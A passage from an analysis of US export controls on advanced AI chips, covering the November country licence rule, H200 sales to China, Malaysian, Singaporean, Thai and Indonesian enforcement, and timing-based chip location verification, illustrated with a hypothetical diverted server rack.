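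Nvidia has long argued that controls of this kind are self-defeating. According to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026), Jensen Huang has maintained that selling chips in China keeps the country dependent on US technology. By the same argument, a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil who cannot get Nvidia chips, or cannot tell when they will come, will turn to Huawei, build its software around Huawei's chips and stay with them.

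There is little evidence so far for Nvidia's argument. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by early 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Chinese developers had strong political reasons to buy Chinese chips but still preferred American ones, which perform better, are available in larger quantities and have more mature software. Chinese manufacturers that cannot meet demand at home have few chips to export to Johor. But Grunewald and Fist's count is now almost two years old, and Nvidia's argument gets stronger as Chinese chips improve. Licensing delays also matter more than outright refusals here, because a data centre operator that has borrowed money to buy servers cannot leave the building empty for long.

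Other US companies made the same argument in 2025 against the AI Diffusion Rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote that the rule would shrink the global market for US chip companies by 80 percent and hand it to the Chinese. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted the government to keep the security standards for data centres but drop the limits on quantity for middle-tier countries, because he thought the limits would drive those countries to Chinese suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, objected that the Biden administration had rushed the rule out in its last days without consulting the industry.

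The November rule meets many of these critics' objections. It adds five countries, not most of the world, and has no national caps. The largest concession to the cloud companies is the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers. Under the Diffusion Rule, even an American company with the best available authorisation could have placed no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. Microsoft can now build as much as it likes in Malaysia if the exporter files reports and the data centre does not rent too much to Chinese firms.

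Nvidia benefits less from the exclusion, which covers only some of its customers, and local firms do not benefit at all. As Queiroz complains, a Brazilian company fitting out a data centre may need permission that an American multinational in Brazil does not, even though Brazil designed its tax incentives to attract both. Local companies will probably end up owning the land and buildings while American companies own the chips. Washington may be happy with that result, but it is unrelated to preventing diversion.

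The security argument for the exclusion is that US prosecutors can subpoena an American company and reach its executives, and that the monthly reports on its purchases must list the equipment, quantities and recipients. Still, the most serious criminal case so far concerns insiders at Super Micro, an American company, and the seller named in Megaspeed's $804 million order is Californian. Those companies were sellers and the exclusion is for buyers, but they show that a US address is weak evidence of good conduct. If shell companies are the reason for licensing by country, BIS should expect someone to set one up headquartered in Delaware or California. An exclusion open to any company that accepted the same reporting and inspections, wherever its headquarters, would serve the security purpose without favouring American companies.

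### Selling H200s to China while licensing Malaysia

In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits include Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, and exclude the newer Blackwell chips. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25 percent of the sales revenue.

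Under the conditions in the Federal Register text, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

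A bank in Kuala Lumpur and a technology company in Shenzhen both need a licence for an H200, but the Shenzhen company at least knows the standard by which BIS will judge its application. Licensing the seller does not remove the risk of the military and intelligence uses that BIS fears. The cap is not very tight either. If American customers had bought 1.32 million H200s, it would permit 660,000 for China, which would have as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the smuggled chips there. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated in December 2025 that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, until then the strongest Nvidia chip on legal sale in China.

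Defenders of the policy can answer that licensed sales differ from smuggling because BIS knows who bought the chips and can stop the sales, and because the chips are a generation or more old. On this view, the country licence protects the remaining restriction, on Blackwell and its successors. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026): "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." The two rules are compatible if the emphasis is on "most advanced".

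The country licence and the January policy fit together less well for the H200. Every H200 that BIS approves for China reduces the harm that a smuggled one would add, and with it the benefit of making Malaysian buyers apply for a licence. The country licence is still useful for Blackwell chips, which Shanghai Shuoyao pledged for its loan. BIS could reduce the inconsistency by limiting the country licence to chips too powerful for the January policy, or by presuming approval for less powerful chips in the five countries. The diplomatic damage would be harder to repair, because Washington is asking partner governments to accept a burden to keep chips from China while taking a share of the revenue from selling them there.

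### What the researchers recommend

Supporters of country licences sometimes cite the think tanks that documented the smuggling. The main CNAS paper does not go that far. Grunewald and Fist published it in June 2025, a month after the Trump administration dropped the worldwide licence requirement, and would have had every opportunity to ask for a narrower one. They made six recommendations instead:

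- Chip companies and distributors should investigate their customers more thoroughly and report to BIS on how they do it.
- BIS should require notification whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip.
- Chip designers should add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China.
- Commerce and the intelligence agencies should collect and share more information on smuggling.
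- Congress should pay whistleblowers and let private citizens sue violators for a share of the penalty.
- Congress should give BIS the $313 million budget.

None of these measures is a country licence, and none limits remote rental. The notification requirement comes closest to a licence, since BIS would learn who holds which chips, but the seller would not have to wait for permission. This would remove most of the burden on honest buyers. However, BIS could not refuse a sale in advance, so it would have to spot a suspicious order and act while the servers were still on their way. The paper relies on licensing only in its proposal to make location checks a condition of import, and the November rule gives BIS far more licences to which it could attach such a condition. The paper neither opposes nor endorses country licences.

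Licensing by country is also not the position of the institutions connected to the proposal. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy. Fist is an adjunct fellow there and directs emerging technology policy at IFP, while Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a separate think tank. IFP's H200 calculation concerns direct sales to China, and someone could share IFP's concern about those sales without supporting a licence requirement for Thailand.

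The analysts at SemiAnalysis believe the smuggling is very large, but even they are uneasy about the remedy. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, published in November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They called themselves "strong believers in some restrictions" but warned that badly designed ones would damage US interests and that politicians were not thinking through the consequences.

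## Checks by host governments and on the chips themselves

A licence requirement lets BIS stop a sale before the servers leave the factory. After that, Washington depends on others to notice if they are diverted. Host governments can police what leaves their territory, and the chips can provide evidence of their location. Either check might make a country licence requirement unnecessary if it worked well enough, but neither does yet. Malaysia does not know who imports the chips, and a failed location check matters only if somebody can withhold the next shipment.

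### Malaysia's export permit

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) introduced a permit requirement for every export, transshipment and transit of advanced AI chips (MITI, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). Bringing the chips into Malaysia needs no permit.

MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* requires an exporter to email the ministry an assessment form at least 30 days before the shipment. The exporter lists the model and number of chips, the end user, the route and the carrier, and states whether the end user is a military body or under sanctions. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. The requirement also applies in free trade zones. It starts at a TPP of 4,800 or less, under a third of an H100's, so it covers practically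 any chip a smuggler would want.

A person who knowingly fails to comply faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. Even an unintentional breach can bring five years in prison. The maximum fine for a company is RM20 million, about US$5 million. That would buy roughly one and a half of the GB300 racks that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered, so prison is probably the better deterrent.

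It is less clear which shipments the law covers. The permit rests on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets the ministry control goods that are not on its list of strategic items. The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), requires exporters to notify the ministry only if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese company training a shopping assistant does not obviously have such a link. The guideline nevertheless tells exporters to send the form for any chip that meets the technical specification, and the then trade minister, Tengku Zafrul, told parliament that all such shipments need a permit, according to the state news agency, Bernama. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* left open how closely the ministry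 would scrutinise sales to Chinese technology companies for purposes unrelated to weapons.

A smuggler could use that gap as a legal defence. MITI could close it by adding the chips to the strategic items list, because listed goods need a permit whatever their purpose. In July 2025 it said it was considering this. A year later, Malaysia still described the chips as "unlisted" in a notification recorded as the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). It also cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which concerns weapons of mass destruction.

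A permit application must include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin, so for an honest exporter the permit adds paperwork to a US licence but little scrutiny. The permit requirement does more against dishonest exporters, because Malaysian prosecutors can now charge them under Malaysian law. Before July 2025, a trader who sent Nvidia servers from Port Klang to Shanghai with truthful customs papers may have broken only American law, because Malaysia does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally.

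Malaysian authorities have yet to show that they will enforce the permit requirement. MITI's November 2026 statements on Megaspeed cited the requirement but mentioned no permits granted or refused under it, and no prosecution. In August 2025 Collmann Griffin, a former BIS adviser, speculated that Washington might loosen its rules for Malaysia in return for the new controls (Export Compliance Daily, *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs*), but BIS put Malaysia on its list anyway.

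### What Malaysia asked Washington for

The Malaysian government changed its position quickly as the Megaspeed scandal grew. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had no credible evidence or formal foreign request. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports both his comments and a statement three days later from his ministry, MITI, that its visits to data centres housing Speedmatrix had not cleared the company of anything. By then MITI was checking with customs whether the chips had left the country. *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the ministry as adding that Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls".

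After the US rule came out, Johari told data centre operators to comply with it and said it would give investors "clear direction". He also wanted Washington to explain how the licensing would work and what the rule meant for data centres serving third parties. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying that Malaysia had still received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data centre tenants: "We cannot simply accuse." The next day his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review, under Malaysian rather than US law, of whether chips had been re-exported (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

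On 1 December Johari asked parliament how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list of the importers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that the names would let Malaysia track shipments in a public registry. The government has also told all 117 approved data centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven firms that BIS blacklisted in November.

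Malaysia lacks the list partly because it does not require an import permit. Customs sees the servers arrive, but trade statistics group AI servers with ordinary ones. An official who does not know that 1,000 chips arrived cannot notice that 400 are missing. BIS could fill this gap by sharing its records. Under the country licence, it will now learn of each proposed sale to a Malaysian buyer before the chips ship, and the reports on US-headquartered buyers cover most of the rest. Malaysian inspectors would then know where to look, though they would still lack records of chips that arrived before November. Malaysia could also introduce its own import permit, which would give it the information without waiting for the US to share it.

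The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that, the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but refused any similar condition for companies from other countries. He was talking about chips that Malaysia produces, so he was not endorsing the licence for chips sent there. His remarks do show that he will not agree to terms that keep Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia.

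### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore distinguishes most sharply between its own law and America's. "We do not enforce America's export controls," Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). He said that Singapore does help American officials carry out checks, as its police did at Megaspeed in June 2025, and investigates possible breaches of Singaporean law. The alleged breach in the server case now before its courts is fraud against the suppliers. In a 16 November statement quoted in Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026), the government said it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

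This approach works when somebody has lied to a supplier in Singapore or moved goods through the country, but it works less well against a company that has only its office there. Wong said the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia went to other countries without entering Singapore, so Singapore's customs officers had nothing to inspect. He also said Singapore had not received all the information it had requested from the United States. Twelve days earlier, Singapore's authorities had complained of "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts, and Anwar said on 13 November that neither country had sent Malaysia a formal request. Washington had asked Nvidia for its sales records, Singapore had jurisdiction over Megaspeed, and many of the buildings where the servers were supposed to be were in Malaysia, but a country licence does not make the three governments share what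 they know.

Thailand has been the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the government was prepared for the rule. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment," she said. She promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centres, but did not say what form it would take. An easy first step would be to ask any large buyer where it plans to run its servers, because Thailand has little room for an order the size of OBON's.

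Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its likely effects. Earlier in 2026, in an inquiry that the FBI requested, Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found unused server racks without their graphics processors. Ang writes that this suggests the chips were never installed there. The empty racks do not show where the chips went, or even that they reached Indonesia. The raid did uncover something that the paperwork had not revealed, but it took a foreign request to prompt it.

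### Rented chips never cross the border

An export permit applies when a chip leaves the country. If a Chinese company rents a server in Johor and uses it from Hangzhou, the chips stay in Malaysia, and Malaysian customs has no part in the transaction.

Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users either. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. The closest thing to a local limit is a private one set by Nvidia, which requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to at most 49 percent of the services they offer. A partner could stay within that cap and still exceed the threshold in the US rental control many times over.

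Malaysia could pass a disclosure law, but it has little reason to hurry. Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion (44 percent) of approved investment in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers use about 700 megawatts by the industry estimate. Host-government checks therefore cannot replace the November rule for rentals. BIS has to rely on what operators disclose and on its power to cut off those that mislead it.

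### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Location verification would tell the authorities whether a chip is still roughly where its owner says it is. Satellite positioning is a poor fit for a chip inside a metal rack in a windowless building, so most proposals use the time that a signal takes to travel. A check could work like this:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
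2. The chip signs the number with a secret digital key, unique to that chip, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.
4. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other servers repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the resulting circles.

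Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is random. The method also depends on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip is at most 0.005 × 300,000 = 1,500 kilometres away. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 1,000 kilometres, but 1,500 kilometres is the more cautious figure because part of the route might not be fibre. The true distance is usually below both limits, since cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to compute its signature.

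The island of Hainan, in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Telling Johor from Singapore is harder, because the two city centres are only about 25 kilometres apart. Light in fibre covers that distance in an eighth of a millisecond, and ordinary variations in network delay can easily be larger than that. A timing check could therefore support a condition that a chip stay out of China, but not one that it stay in a particular building.

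Thailand needs a denser network of servers. The southern tip of China's Yunnan province is little more than 800 kilometres from Bangkok, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Bangkok could in principle come from China. The reply would have to arrive within about 5 milliseconds to rule that out, and for a data centre in northern Thailand the server would have to be much closer than Bangkok.

A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested or the route indirect. No reply is even harder to interpret, because a chip that is switched off or packed in a crate cannot answer, wherever it is. This is why Grunewald and Fist would put the burden of proof on the owner. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, and it cannot identify who is using the chip. A rack in Johor that works all day for a Chinese company will still pass the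 location check.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind. In December 2025 it described monitoring software that customers could choose to install. Reuters reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, starting with the Blackwell generation. Nvidia plans to demand location checks from non-US cloud firms, which would make the tool compulsory for many operators in Southeast Asia. According to Voltgrid News, the tool covers 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

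Under this arrangement, Nvidia checks its own customers. This is better than having no check, and Nvidia knows its chips better than any government does. But Nvidia also wants to sell more chips, and its assurances about Megaspeed's chips are still open to doubt. BIS would have a stronger check if Nvidia supplied the software and someone else held the results.

Nvidia objects to the government making such features mandatory in hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should have no backdoors or "kill switches", because hackers could exploit any control that lets someone disable a chip remotely. He contrasted such controls with software that the owner chooses to run. This is a good objection to remote shutdown, but a much weaker one to a signed reply to a timing signal, which gives nobody the power to turn a chip off. Nvidia's commercial worry is more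 serious, since foreign buyers may distrust any chip that reports to an American server. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and the company denied that there were any.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location verification mandatory instead of leaving it to Nvidia. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or that someone had tampered with its verification mechanism. Supporters of tighter chip controls have also tried to add measures to the annual defence bill. The Senate's version for fiscal 2026 included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but negotiators left it out of the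 final text in December 2025.

BIS could require location checks in the five listed countries through licence conditions, without waiting for Congress. For buyers under the US exclusion, it would have to make the checks a term of the exclusion. A statute like Cotton's bill would cover both groups, as well as buyers in countries that BIS has not listed.

### A rack that never arrives

Suppose a Singapore company orders one GB300 rack, with 72 chips, for about $3.2 million and lists a data centre in Johor as the destination. The rack leaves a factory in Taiwan but never reaches Johor.

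The US licence review is the earliest chance to stop the sale. If the company has no space at the data centre, a BIS officer can find that out by telephone and deny the licence, so the rack stays in Taiwan. If the company has a real lease on space for 50 racks and has installed 30, BIS will probably approve the sale.

Malaysia's options depend on the rack's route. If it lands at a Malaysian port, customs officers will not be expecting it, because it needed no import permit. The company is supposed to file a form and wait 30 days before sending the rack on to China. A smuggler will not file, so customs officers would have to find the crate themselves. If they did, Malaysian prosecutors could bring a case, though the defence would question whether the chips had anything to do with weapons. If the rack flies straight from Taiwan to China, the Malaysian permit does not apply. Singapore's police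 could still investigate the company for lying to the seller, but they would need a tip-off, and most of the evidence would be abroad.

Under a location check, the 72 chips should start responding to a server in Singapore soon after the delivery date. They do not respond, but that alone doesn't show whether they are in China or in a crate in a Johor warehouse. With a deadline of, say, 60 days, the owner has to produce the rack or explain why it can't, and an inspector who visits the data centre finds empty floor where the rack should be.

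By then the chips may have been running in China for weeks, and none of these checks will recover them. If the sale needed a licence, BIS can deny a licence for the company's next order from any seller. If the sale did not need one, the company can buy from another supplier, as Megaspeed apparently did after Nvidia cut it off.
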